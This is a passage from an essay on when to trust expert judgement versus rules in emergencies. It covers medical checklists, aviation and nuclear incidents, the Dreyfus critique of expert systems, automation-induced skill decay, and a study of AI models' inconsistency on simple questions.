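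A later trial found an even larger benefit. *Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department* (Dryver, Lundager Forberg and colleagues, 2021) reports 76 simulations with 41 teams during their normal shifts in four Swedish emergency departments. The crises included septic shock, poisoning and severe asthma. Without a checklist, teams gave a median of 38.8 per cent of the recommended treatments within fifteen minutes. With a checklist on a shared screen, the median was 85.7 per cent. Physicians ordered the standard first treatment in all but three simulations, so the checklists must have helped mainly with the less familiar later treatments.

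However, the researchers told the teams in advance that the diagnosis would be obvious, and an investigator put the correct checklist on the screen. Identifying the problem is one of the hardest parts of a real emergency, and Klein's fire commanders had to work out for themselves what kind of fire they were facing. Dryver and colleagues showed that a list is very useful once somebody has identified the problem, but they didn't test whether teams would choose the right list. They also found that the benefit didn't depend on the senior physician's experience, but 25 of the 31 physicians were still in specialist training, so the trial provides little evidence about veterans.

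Some evidence suggests that lists can hinder experts. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Some doctors first read an accurate list of everything visible in the picture, including irrelevant details. The list made doctors in training more accurate but made dermatologists and family doctors less accurate, presumably because it drew their attention away from what they would otherwise have looked at. This was a list of things to notice, whereas the emergency checklists mainly listed things to do. An expert may benefit from a reminder to give a second drug and still be better off examining the patient without a list.

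### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had long documented mistakes in intuitive judgement, and Klein had long admired experts, so they expected to disagree about when to trust intuition. Over several years, they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment with valid cues, which are signs reliably linked to what is happening or about to happen. People also need enough practice there, with quick and clear feedback, to learn what the cues mean.

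A fire officer can learn to sense that a burning building is about to collapse, because there is probably some sign beforehand. The public has no such sign of where a share price is heading, because traders would already have acted on it. Long-term political events are similarly unpredictable. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated and experienced experts forecast them no better than untrained people who read newspapers.

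Feedback can also teach people the wrong thing. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined these patients by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between. This gave them the disease, and each new case must have made him more confident in his intuition.

Rare crises often have valid cues, but people don't get enough practice to learn them. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports has been unexpectedly damaged. There may be plenty of warning signs, but the firefighters have never had a chance to learn them. Long experience of ordinary work, such as a controller's twenty years of handling normal traffic, doesn't solve this problem. According to Larrick and Feiler, people stop improving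 when their practice no longer challenges them, and skill in one field rarely carries over to another. Feedback after a real crisis is also poor, because people learn how their decision turned out but not how the alternatives would have.

Experts can't rely on their own confidence to judge whether a problem is within their skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he could see how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling didn't go away. Klein replies that good experts can often tell when a situation is abnormal, as the officer in the burning house did. They may still be wrong about what to do next.

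Rules have an advantage in rare emergencies because an event that is rare for one person may be common across a profession. If one operator in a hundred meets a certain emergency during a career, a profession of 10,000 people will have about a hundred cases to learn from. An operator can't build intuition from one case, but investigators can study all hundred and write a procedure. Simulators can also let operators practise emergencies they have never met, but only those the designers have thought of.

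Rules lose this advantage when an event is new to the whole profession. Kahneman and Klein list what a formula needs: the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change. An unprecedented crisis has no body of similar cases, and it may not meet the other requirements either.

### How rare do unforeseen crises have to be?

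An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the share of crises that the rule-writers foresaw. Suppose that strict rule-following succeeds in 99 per cent of foreseen crises and 20 per cent of unforeseen ones, while experts who use their own judgement succeed in 95 per cent and 70 per cent. If *u* is the share of crises that are unforeseen, rules succeed more often overall when

0.04 × (1 − *u*) > 0.50 × *u*,

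which means when *u* is below about 7.4 per cent. The 0.04 is the advantage of rules in a foreseen crisis, and the 0.50 is the advantage of experts in an unforeseen one.

This calculation treats all failures as equally bad. If a failure in an unforeseen crisis is ten times as bad as a failure in a foreseen one, the 0.50 becomes 5, and rules are better only when *u* is below about 0.8 per cent. The table shows what happens in 1,000 crises, counting each failure as 1 if the crisis was foreseen and 10 if it was not.

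| Unforeseen crises per 1,000 | Failures with rules | Failures with experts | Cost with rules | Cost with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 51 | 50 | 65 |
| 10 | 18 | 53 | 90 | 80 |
| 50 | 50 | 63 | 410 | 198 |
| 100 | 89 | 75 | 809 | 345 |

When ten in every 1,000 crises are unforeseen, experts fail about three times as often as rules but do less damage. An organisation that counts only failures would think its rules were working very well, and might not discover its mistake until a disaster happened.

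Organisations can also let experts follow the rules and override them when they don't seem to fit. Suppose again that ten crises in 1,000 are unforeseen, and that experts recognise half of these and use their own judgement. This gives 2.5 more successes than always following the rules. Each mistaken override in a foreseen crisis lowers the chance of success by four percentage points, so it would take about 63 mistaken overrides, in over 6 per cent of foreseen crises, to cancel the gain. If failures in unforeseen crises did ten times as much harm as those in foreseen ones, it would take about 625.

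These figures favour discretion because they assume that experts do nearly as well as the rules in foreseen crises. In some real emergencies, departing from the rule is far more dangerous than this assumes. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite their collision-avoidance system's command to climb. An organisation also can't know in advance what share of its crises will be unforeseen. It can check how many of its past crises had a procedure that worked, but with only twenty, it can't tell whether the true share is 0.5 per cent or 5 per cent.

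### Are programmed systems "at best competent"?

The Dreyfus brothers thought that programs built from experts' stated rules would never match the experts. In their essay on Socrates and expert systems, they called such programs "at best competent". One of their examples was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he began in 1947 and based on rules he got from masters of the game. It once beat a state champion, who then won six games against it by mail. After 35 years of work, Samuel said that it could beat any amateur, but he feared that bringing in more experts was improving it less and less.

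Chess was a harder case for the brothers. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Hubert Dreyfus wrote that one chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, found that journalists later turned this into a prediction that computers would never play good chess, which many people remember as his own. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Dreyfus said he had held from the beginning that a computer could in principle play at that level. His report implies this, but it also puts chess in a table of "uncomputable games".

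Dreyfus was pessimistic about chess programs because there are far too many possible games for a computer to examine them all. Claude Shannon had estimated at least 10<sup>120</sup>. A program therefore has to ignore most moves, and Dreyfus thought that human masters knew which moves to ignore but could never turn that knowledge into rules.

Deep Blue's programmers also drew on the masters' knowledge by storing 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position had come up before, the program gave extra credit to moves that strong players had often chosen and won with, and it sometimes played such a move without searching. Martin and Williams argue that Dreyfus had overlooked this possibility. The programmers didn't need masters to explain their skill because they had a record of the masters' moves. Goldberg had similarly built formulas from clinicians' diagnoses instead of asking them how they diagnosed.

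The brothers could fairly reply that their claim was about rules that experts state, and that Deep Blue did not rely on those alone. But this makes their claim much less important for someone deciding whether to automate a job, because Deep Blue still ran on explicit rules and beat the best human player. Later programs didn't need human games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs.

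AlphaZero is a learned system, and the Dreyfus brothers had been more open-minded about those. In their 1992 paper on artificial experts, they saw no obvious theoretical reason why neural networks couldn't master chess and other isolated fields. They worried more about how a network would respond to cases outside its training, because two networks could give the same answers on every training case and completely different answers on a new one. They retold a legend about a network the army had trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It seemed to work until somebody noticed that all the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all the pictures without them on cloudy days.

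The brothers thought that human experts avoid this problem because similar early lessons give them similar ideas of what matters. They therefore expected a network would have to learn a beginner's concepts before it could learn properly from experience. AlphaZero shows that this isn't necessary in chess. Their worry about unfamiliar cases was better founded, since learned systems can still fail badly in conditions unlike those they were trained on.

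They also doubted that networks would achieve general intelligence in the next century, but progress has been faster than they expected. Martin and Williams tested ChatGPT on logical proofs after its release in 2022 and found that deductive logic was not among its strengths. By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so "at best competent" no longer plausibly describes what machines in general can do. Mathematics differs from dangerous work, though, because people can check a proof before they rely on it. A controller with two aircraft converging has no time to check a machine's answer so carefully.

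### Expert machines and inexpert people

The brothers' warning about people doesn't depend on their claim about machines, because even an expert machine can prevent the people who work with it from becoming experts. Chess players kept their skill after Deep Blue because they went on playing their own games. But a controller loses practice if a machine takes over most of the decisions. A better machine may make this worse, because it leaves people fewer decisions, and those are likely to be the most unusual.

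In 1992 the brothers also worried that, even where people keep making the decisions, experts might abandon their intuition. When computers give experts information they have never had before, they may invent new rules for using it instead of relying on the intuition they already have. The brothers wanted researchers to find out which displays improve people's intuition after enough experience with them, and did not conclude that experts should do without computers.

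Better machines could weaken the brothers' argument in another way, because it assumes that a person has to take over in situations the rules don't cover. The loss of human expertise would matter much less for safety if a machine could handle unforeseen crises better than the people supervising it. But if the machine fails in crises its designers didn't foresee, the organisation will need experts after it has stopped producing them.

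## Why rules fail in situations nobody foresaw

The second step of the argument is that no set of rules covers every situation. People who study emergency procedures largely agree. In *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005) say that it is impossible to write a checklist for every situation, and that crews would struggle to find the right page in a handbook that covered them all. But people don't necessarily do better without rules when they meet something new. That depends on how the rules fail and on what people can see and do at the time.

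### Four kinds of failure

Sometimes no rule applies. In *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, written for NASA, Burian and Barshi (2003) reviewed reports that pilots had voluntarily sent to a US safety database. One pilot couldn't retract the landing gear and found no checklist for the problem in the aircraft's or the company's manuals.

Rules can also conflict. Another crew in the database received an alert while taxiing. On their emergency checklist, the alert was a maintenance matter that did not affect the flight, so they took off. They did not consult the list of equipment that has to work before departure until they were in the air. On that list, the same alert was a reason not to take off.

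A rule can apply to a situation as written and still do harm. On the Boeing 757, the checklist for smoke included switching off two fans. This is harmless in flight, but on the ground one of those fans provides the main cooling for the aircraft's equipment, which may overheat if the crew follows the checklist there. Automated rules can fail in the same way. Burian and colleagues describe an accident at Gottröra in Sweden in 1991, in which ice damaged an airliner's engines on take-off and made them surge. An automatic system then increased engine power, which made the surging worse and contributed to the failure of both engines. Neither the pilots nor the airline knew the system existed.

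Finally, a person or a machine may misread the situation, so that a rule meant for a different one takes effect. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) cites the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "-33". But the autopilot was in a mode that treats this number as a vertical speed, so the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries also made this kind of error when they classified friendly aircraft as missiles.

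Operators usually know when they can't find a rule, and they can see that two rules conflict once they have read both. They may not notice that a rule is harmful or that they have misread the situation, because they seem to be following procedure correctly. Better improvisation would not have saved the aircraft at Strasbourg unless somebody on board had first realised that something was wrong.

Mosier argues that intuition is a poor guide to this kind of error. An experienced pilot can look out of the window and see that it is time to descend, but a digital display doesn't look wrong the way a runway does. Pilots have to check deliberately whether the numbers and modes are consistent. Even this may not be enough. In 1996 a blocked sensor caused false airspeed readings on the captain's display and in the autopilot of a Boeing 757. The autopilot pitched the nose up by 18 degrees while the automatic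 throttles cut the power. The crew agreed that the backup airspeed indicator was correct but never used it to fly the aircraft, which crashed.

### How many situations are there?

Suppose that engineers describe an emergency by 20 features, such as altitude and runway length, and give each feature three possible values. The number of combinations is

3<sup>20</sup> = 3,486,784,401.

An engineer who considered one combination per second, without sleeping, would need about 110 years to decide on a response to each.

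The number of possible combinations doesn't favour experts over rules, because a rule doesn't have to mention every feature. A rule that depends on *k* of the 20 features covers 3<sup>20 − *k*</sup> combinations, so one that depends only on whether an engine is on fire covers more than a billion. Dreyfus and Dreyfus relied on the same kind of grouping when they argued that pilots remember typical situations, since one remembered situation can stand for many combinations that call for the same action.

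A better objection is that simple rules go wrong when several things happen at once. With 20 features that can each take three values, engineers must check C(20, *m*) × 3<sup>*m*</sup> cases to cover every combination of values for every group of *m* features, where C(20, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* features from 20. That is 1,710 cases for pairs of features, 30,780 for groups of three and about 3.8 million for groups of five. Nobody could write that many checklists, although a computer could run that many simulations. Burian and colleagues suspect that checklists for several unrelated failures at once may be impossible to write.

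A feature that nobody listed is a harder problem. If a twenty-first feature matters, each of the 3.5 billion combinations covers three different situations, and the rules give the same response in all of them. Testing combinations of the original 20 features can't reveal this, because the three situations look identical in the test. Even an obvious feature can easily be left out. The smoke checklist didn't account for aircraft being on the ground, though its writers certainly knew that aircraft spend time there.

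In chess, the board and the rules contain everything that matters, so there are no unlisted features for a program to miss. This is one reason why a program's success at chess is little evidence of how it would handle an emergency. Dreyfus and Dreyfus made a similar point in 1979 about medical programs, which they thought matched experts only when the experts were limited to the same test results. A doctor on a ward can also see that the patient looks frightened. In the house fire that Klein and colleagues described, the officer noticed an odd quietness that probably wasn't on anybody's list. But people have this advantage only when they can perceive the missing feature, and an operator who relies on a screen may perceive little beyond what its designers chose to display.

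### What a rule leaves undecided

Even with a complete list of features, somebody would still have to decide whether a rule's words fit the case at hand. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein described a pupil who is taught to keep adding two. The pupil answers correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, believing that this follows the same pattern. The teacher could add a second rule explaining how to apply the first, but the pupil might misunderstand that too. Wittgenstein concluded that explanations have to end somewhere, and that people can follow rules because they share training and habits.

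The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied a related idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans a child's electric toy car. The rule-makers may never have thought about toy cars, and so never decided whether a quiet park matters more than a child's fun. Hart called this feature of rules their "open texture". He argued that it arises because rule-makers can't foresee every case, and so can't settle in advance exactly what they want. When an unforeseen case arises, someone has to decide which aim matters more.

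Hart also thought that most cases are clear, and the same is true of emergencies. The meaning of an engine-fire light, for example, is obvious. Designers can also replace vague terms such as "low pressure" with numbers, which make it clear when a rule applies. But the response may still be wrong in a case the designers didn't consider.

### Nuclear crews with procedures that didn't fit

After a reactor shuts down in an emergency, American operators must follow written procedures step by step. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examined what operators do when those procedures don't fully cover the situation. The researchers designed two types of emergency, with different versions for two nuclear plants. They filmed up to eleven crews at each plant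 handling the emergencies in a training simulator and analysed 38 cases.

Some of the difficulties were examples of open texture. At one step, crews had to say whether pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing". Operators learn to answer yes even when the pressure is falling, if they are cooling the plant on purpose, because the step is meant to detect a fault. Another instruction let crews start an emergency water supply (safety injection) if conditions "degrade". At one plant, most crews didn't realise the choice was theirs, and waited for a numerical limit elsewhere in the procedures. At the other plant, some crews began to consider safety injection after a smaller deterioration.

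In another case, the right instructions existed but some crews couldn't reach them. Operators move from one procedure to the next according to the symptoms they see at particular steps. If a symptom appeared after the crew had passed the step that checked for it, the procedures no longer led to the instructions they needed.

The procedures conflicted most clearly with good sense after crews had restored the water that carries heat away from the reactor. The crews then returned, as required, to an earlier procedure, which included closing the valves they had just opened to let the water in. All eight crews that reached this step skipped it. One supervisor explained, "We opened them intentionally, I am not going to close them again."

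Seven of these crews then reached a step that required safety injection if pressure was below a certain level. The pressure was too low in every case, and every crew skipped the step. Five were right to skip it, because the pressure had dropped mainly because of the cooling. The other two had a leaking valve and mistook its effects for those of the cooling. One of them later noticed another reason for safety injection and started it. The other was unusual because four of its five members knew about the exercise in advance and left the supervisor to work out the problem.

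Crews that departed from the procedures therefore avoided one serious mistake, but two of them made another. In each scenario, about one crew in ten failed to find the source of the problem. Roth and colleagues point out that crews who followed the procedures by rote would still have prevented severe damage to the reactor core, but only after conditions had become much worse. The procedures were this robust because they were based mainly on symptoms, such as a falling water level. The hospital checklists for low blood pressure with no known cause are similar.

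Roth and colleagues chose situations that the procedures handled badly, so their results don't show how often such situations occur. They accepted that the results could be read as a reason to rewrite these procedures, but they preferred to train operators in judgement as well, because real accidents often involve combinations of faults that nobody foresaw.

### Textbook emergencies and the rest

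Burian and colleagues studied 107 reports that pilots had filed in the safety database between January 1999 and July 2000, and found a marked difference between emergencies that fit the rules and those that didn't. They called an emergency "textbook" if it generally involved a single malfunction, crews practised it often in simulators, and a good checklist existed for it.

| Type of emergency | Reports | Handled well | Share handled well |
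|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 22 | 19 | 86% |
| Other | 85 | 6 | 7% |

One pilot wrote that simulator training made a first engine shutdown in 20 years of flying feel like the thousandth. Few crews in the other group had so little difficulty.

These figures don't measure how often real crews cope with unusual emergencies because, as Burian and colleagues warn, pilots file these reports voluntarily, and usually when something has gone badly. A poor checklist also stopped an emergency from counting as textbook and could make the report count as "not handled well", even if the pilots did everything they could. Part of the gap between 86 and 7 per cent therefore comes from the definitions. Emergencies with several faults are also harder to handle, with or without rules.

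Some of the 85 emergencies were also foreseeable. Landing gear that won't retract is a fairly ordinary fault, and a company could quickly write a checklist for it. The study is better evidence that many airlines had incomplete or badly written procedures than that procedures can't work.

Burian and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that people improvise well under pressure. Stress narrows attention and reduces how much people can hold in mind, so they find it harder to combine scattered clues into an explanation. Stress impairs practised physical skills, such as handling the flight controls, much less. A pilot in an unfamiliar emergency may therefore fly well while reasoning badly about what has gone wrong.

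### Two flights

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 had just left LaGuardia airport in New York and was only about 3,000 feet up when it hit a flock of birds and lost almost all thrust in both engines. According to *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account by the US aviation regulator (the FAA), the captain switched on the engine ignition and started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity. He then took control of the aircraft and asked the first officer for the checklist for the loss of both engines.

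This checklist's title matched the emergency, but its three pages suited a failure at high altitude, where crews have time to read and can dive to gain the airspeed they need to restart an engine. The first officer got through most of the first of its three parts. The engines' sensors could show that something was wrong but not what kind of damage the birds had done, so the crew could not quickly tell whether a restart was possible. No procedure could settle whether the captain should aim for a runway or the Hudson River. He chose the river, and all 155 people on board survived.

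US accident investigators (NTSB, 2010) concluded that the checklist did not fully apply but was the best one in the handbook. They found that the captain had improved the outcome by starting the power unit, even though the crew never finished the checklist. They also thought the crew would have been more likely to complete a checklist written for low altitude, and asked for manufacturers to write one. The investigators saw a fixable gap in the rule book as well as good judgement, though people often tell the story of this flight as a triumph of judgement over rules.

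The crew of Qantas flight 32 had much more time. On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on their Airbus A380 soon after it left Singapore with 469 people on board. Fragments tore through the wing and damaged wiring, fuel lines and hydraulics. The aircraft's monitoring system displayed a long series of faults, each with its own procedure. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2013 report, the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures.

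The procedures gave the pilots an orderly way to find out what still worked and to deal with the damaged systems one at a time. But each procedure dealt with one fault and could not allow for the others. Some called for moving fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, but the pilots decided against it because they didn't trust the damaged fuel system. The program that calculated landing distance also failed to produce an answer at first. The first officer removed the settings for a wet runway, since the runway was dry, and the program then showed that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare. They landed, and nobody was hurt.

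In both cases the pilots used parts of procedures and relied on judgement for the rest. A crew did the same in 1988 after an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off their Boeing 737. According to Burian and colleagues, the pilots estimated they had completed all or large parts of 17 checklists in 13 minutes, mostly from memory. One recalled having time to consult the written checklists only twice. Without years of practising standard procedures, they would have had few procedures to draw on when they had to improvise. Like Klein's fire commanders, they seem to have relied on experience to choose among rules they already knew.

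### Brittleness

David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, has tried to explain why some systems cope with surprises and others collapse. He argues that every system works well within a certain range of conditions, but its resources are limited and the world keeps changing, so something will eventually happen outside that range. A system is brittle if its performance then drops suddenly. Woods contrasts brittleness with "graceful extensibility", a system's ability to stretch when events approach or exceed its limits.

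Designers can add rules to widen the range of conditions a system handles, but the new rules don't necessarily change what happens at the limit of that range. They may even make it harder to see that the system is nearing its limit. For example, an autopilot can correct for ice building up on one wing. The aircraft stays level, and the pilots may notice nothing until the autopilot can no longer compensate. They then have to take over an aircraft that is already difficult to fly.

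The nuclear procedures show that rules don't have to be brittle in this way. When the procedures didn't fit the situation, the expected result was a slower and more damaging recovery, but not a melted core. Designers can achieve this with fallback rules that keep the most important things safe while people work out what is happening. Pilots are taught a similar rule, the old advice to fly the aircraft first and deal with the problem second. Such rules work only if a safe holding state exists and the crew can reach it. A reactor crew may be able to keep the core cool for hours, but pilots who have lost their engines don't have that much time.

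Woods's idea is more useful for designing systems than for predicting accidents. If nobody has said beforehand where a system's range ends, people can easily explain any failure afterwards by saying that conditions were outside it. People can be brittle too, as the experienced fire chiefs were at the burning oil tank.

### Do learned systems escape the problem?

A learned system picks up patterns from examples, so it can often respond sensibly to a case that nobody described in advance. The 3<sup>20</sup> possible combinations are therefore a much weaker objection to learned systems than to handwritten rules. A learned system may also use features that its designers never listed or even thought of. Some of these will be useful, but others may be accidental, like the sunny weather in the tank pictures, and the designers may not know which is which.

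Recent evidence shows that learned systems can be very capable and still fail unpredictably on easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers asked each model every question six times.

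The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. The top five averaged 85.8 per cent on this measure. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 per cent on single tries and 92.4 per cent on whole groups. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2 to 63.0 per cent.

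Some of this drop occurs because the system has to be right many times in a row. If each answer had an independent 97.8 per cent chance of being correct, the chance of 16 correct answers would be 0.978<sup>16</sup>, or about 70 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes.

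An ordinary rule-based program usually makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input, so testers who find the mistake can correct it. A learned system may answer a question correctly in testing and then get it wrong in use, and the wrong answer may show little sign of uncertainty. Among the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, answers expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of cases for Anthropic's models, 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. Another AI model labelled the answers, so these figures are approximate.

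In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the usual solution to a well-known puzzle despite a change to a crucial detail. These mistakes resemble a rule applied in the wrong situation, which is worrying for emergencies because a novel situation may look very much like a familiar one. People make similar mistakes. When the researchers asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

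The study doesn't show that people are more reliable than machines. People got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, less than the best models, and they answered each question only once, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been. The researchers had also picked questions that earlier models had got wrong. People and models made different mistakes, which is more useful to know for anyone who wants people to supervise AI. In a larger set of candidate questions, people did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had more trouble with counting objects and reading text in pictures. A person with time to check might therefore catch errors that a machine misses.

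Using one company's model to check another's may help an organisation less than it seems, because both could fail on the same problem. On one question about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they mostly answered the other three correctly.

None of these questions involved an emergency, and the models had no tools and couldn't ask for more information, so the results don't show how an AI system would perform in a control room. Even so, they show that a high average score doesn't establish that a learned system will work every time, even on tasks most people find easy.

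### The improvisations nobody remembers

The Hudson landing and the Qantas flight are famous partly because they ended well, so they are poor evidence of how often improvisation works. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 crews improvise in a crisis and 30 succeed. If half of the successes become famous as improvisation but only a tenth of the failures do, the public hears about 15 successes and 7 failures. Improvisation then seems to work 68 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent. Investigators may also record a failed improvisation as a failure to follow procedures, so it isn't counted as improvisation.

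Luck can make a decision look better than it was. According to *Survival on the Hudson* (AeroSafety World, 2010), the passengers survived the danger of the cold water because boats and rescuers were close by. The available slide-rafts had room for only 110 of the 155 people on board. The captain may well have made the best choice he could, but the same choice over an emptier stretch of water might have ended very differently.

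Cases where following the rules worked are even easier to forget. Burian and colleagues describe a crew whose warning light came on at 35,000 feet, who took out the handbook, ran the checklist and flew on without incident. The researchers' database has the opposite bias to the famous cases. Pilots mostly report emergencies that went badly, so it probably makes crews look worse at handling the unexpected than they are.

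The nuclear study avoids both kinds of selection, since the researchers chose the emergencies beforehand and recorded what every crew did. At the two steps that didn't fit, crews departed from the procedure 15 times and were right 13 times. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small, many crews appear twice, and leaving the valves open was an easy decision. At the harder step, two of seven crews were wrong. Most of the supervisors also talked to a colleague before skipping that step, which a pilot or controller with seconds to act may not have time to do.

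## Skill that is never gained, or is lost through disuse

The third step of the argument is that working under rules keeps people from becoming experts, wears away the expertise they have, or overrides it. The first two effects are easy to confuse, because an operator who never learned to run a plant by hand may make the same mistakes as one who has forgotten how. But an operator who has forgotten may need only a few simulator sessions, while one who never learned needs years of experience that the job no longer provides.

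The complaint about "merely competent" operators mainly concerns newcomers. But most research is on skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, usually in veterans who learned their work before automation.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of how automation wears away skill. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument runs as follows:

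1. Designers automate the work they can specify. Operators keep whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the machine.
2. Operators stop practising. Their timing gets worse, and they find it harder to remember how the plant behaves.
3. Watching is a poor substitute for doing. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.
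4. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong. They then need more skill than usual, but they have less.

An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge thought that an experienced operator who had only watched the process for a long time might also make it swing, and would then struggle to tell whether a fault or clumsy handling was the cause. Operators who take over suddenly also don't know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was behaving.

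Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. Classroom theory would not make up for this, because people understand and remember little of it without practice. She also found it ironic that organisations train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

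Earlier studies supported what she wrote about attention and experienced operators. But her warning about later generations was a prediction that hardly anyone could have tested in 1983.

### Why a better machine can make things worse

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training. Their alarms are rare, so operators don't get the daily practice that frequent alarms would give them. The organisation has to provide that practice instead, and may see little reason to pay for it.

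Whether a better machine leads to more accidents depends on how fast operators lose skill. If operators take over *n* times a year and fail with probability *q*, the expected number of failures is *nq* a year. A machine that halves the number of takeovers therefore causes more failures only if it more than doubles the operators' chance of failing. The figures in this table are invented.

| Machine | Takeovers per year | Chance that the operator fails | Expected failures per year |
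|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 100 | 1% | 1.0 |
| Fairly reliable | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Very reliable | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |

The fairly reliable machine is the most dangerous here, because it hands over often enough to cause trouble but too rarely to keep operators in practice. The very reliable machine is the safest, even though its operators usually fail when it hands over. Since *q* can't be more than 1, improving the machine will eventually reduce the number of failures, however unskilled its operators become. Bainbridge's argument therefore matters most for systems that still hand over fairly often and for those where a single failure would be catastrophic.

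### What airline pilots forgot

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from U.S. airlines, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience. They flew a NASA simulator with different amounts of automation, alongside a second pilot who did what they asked but offered no advice.

The pilots still flew well by hand, although only two of the sixteen said they ever practised with all these aids off. While approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude once in 48 chances with the autopilot on and five times in 48 when flying entirely by hand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did worse when they combined hand-flying with automation. When they broke off a landing, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds if they steered by hand and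 left the throttles on automatic, but only 2 of 32 if they controlled both themselves.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying. Casner and colleagues took away the computer that keeps track of the route and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, as all had once learned to do. Only one of the sixteen completed the exercise without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the approach. Nearly all could still tune in a beacon and fly to it. Their worst mistakes came from failing to check the chart and work out where they were and what came next.

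The researchers also secretly turned off the system that warns of instrument faults and then introduced three faults. In one, a blockage caused every airspeed display to give a false reading. All sixteen pilots said something was wrong, but fifteen followed the false readings until they set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times.

This result does not fit well with the fear that automation destroys intuition. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, much as Klein's fire officer did in the burning house. They had more trouble with the deliberate steps that should have followed, such as comparing instruments and deciding which to believe. An older experiment found a similar pattern. According to Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The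 trainees had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were.

Casner and colleagues had not tested their sixteen pilots years earlier, so they couldn't measure how much skill the pilots had lost. Loss explains the navigation errors well, since all the pilots remembered plenty of training with beacons and none still practised. It explains their trouble with instrument faults less well, because some of them may never have learned to investigate one. Three of the sixteen did not recall much early training in puzzling instrument readings, and those who sometimes practised them at their airline did no better than the rest. Casner told Inside Science that the industry was not really teaching pilots how to investigate a fault.

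Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight tended to make more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering could account for about 31 per cent of the variation in errors between pilots. Following what the computer is doing may help pilots keep their skills, as the researchers suggested, or attentive people may simply be better at navigating. Casner and colleagues also warned that the encouraging result on hand-flying might not hold for future pilots who get less practice at it to begin with.

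### An experiment on forgetting

A later experiment on flight planning tested the same people before and after they used automation. The researchers taught students with no flying experience to work out headings, times and fuel with a circular slide rule, and kept teaching until each student got every question right on a practice test. The students then came back for five sessions, two weeks apart. One group always used the slide rule, another used an automatic version for the middle three sessions, and a third alternated between the two. Forty-six students finished the experiment.

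| Tool used | Students | Correct in first session | Correct in last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule every time | 18 | 70% | 50% |
| Slide rule and automatic version in turn | 12 | 83% | 47% |
| Automatic version in the middle three sessions | 16 | 77% | 37% |

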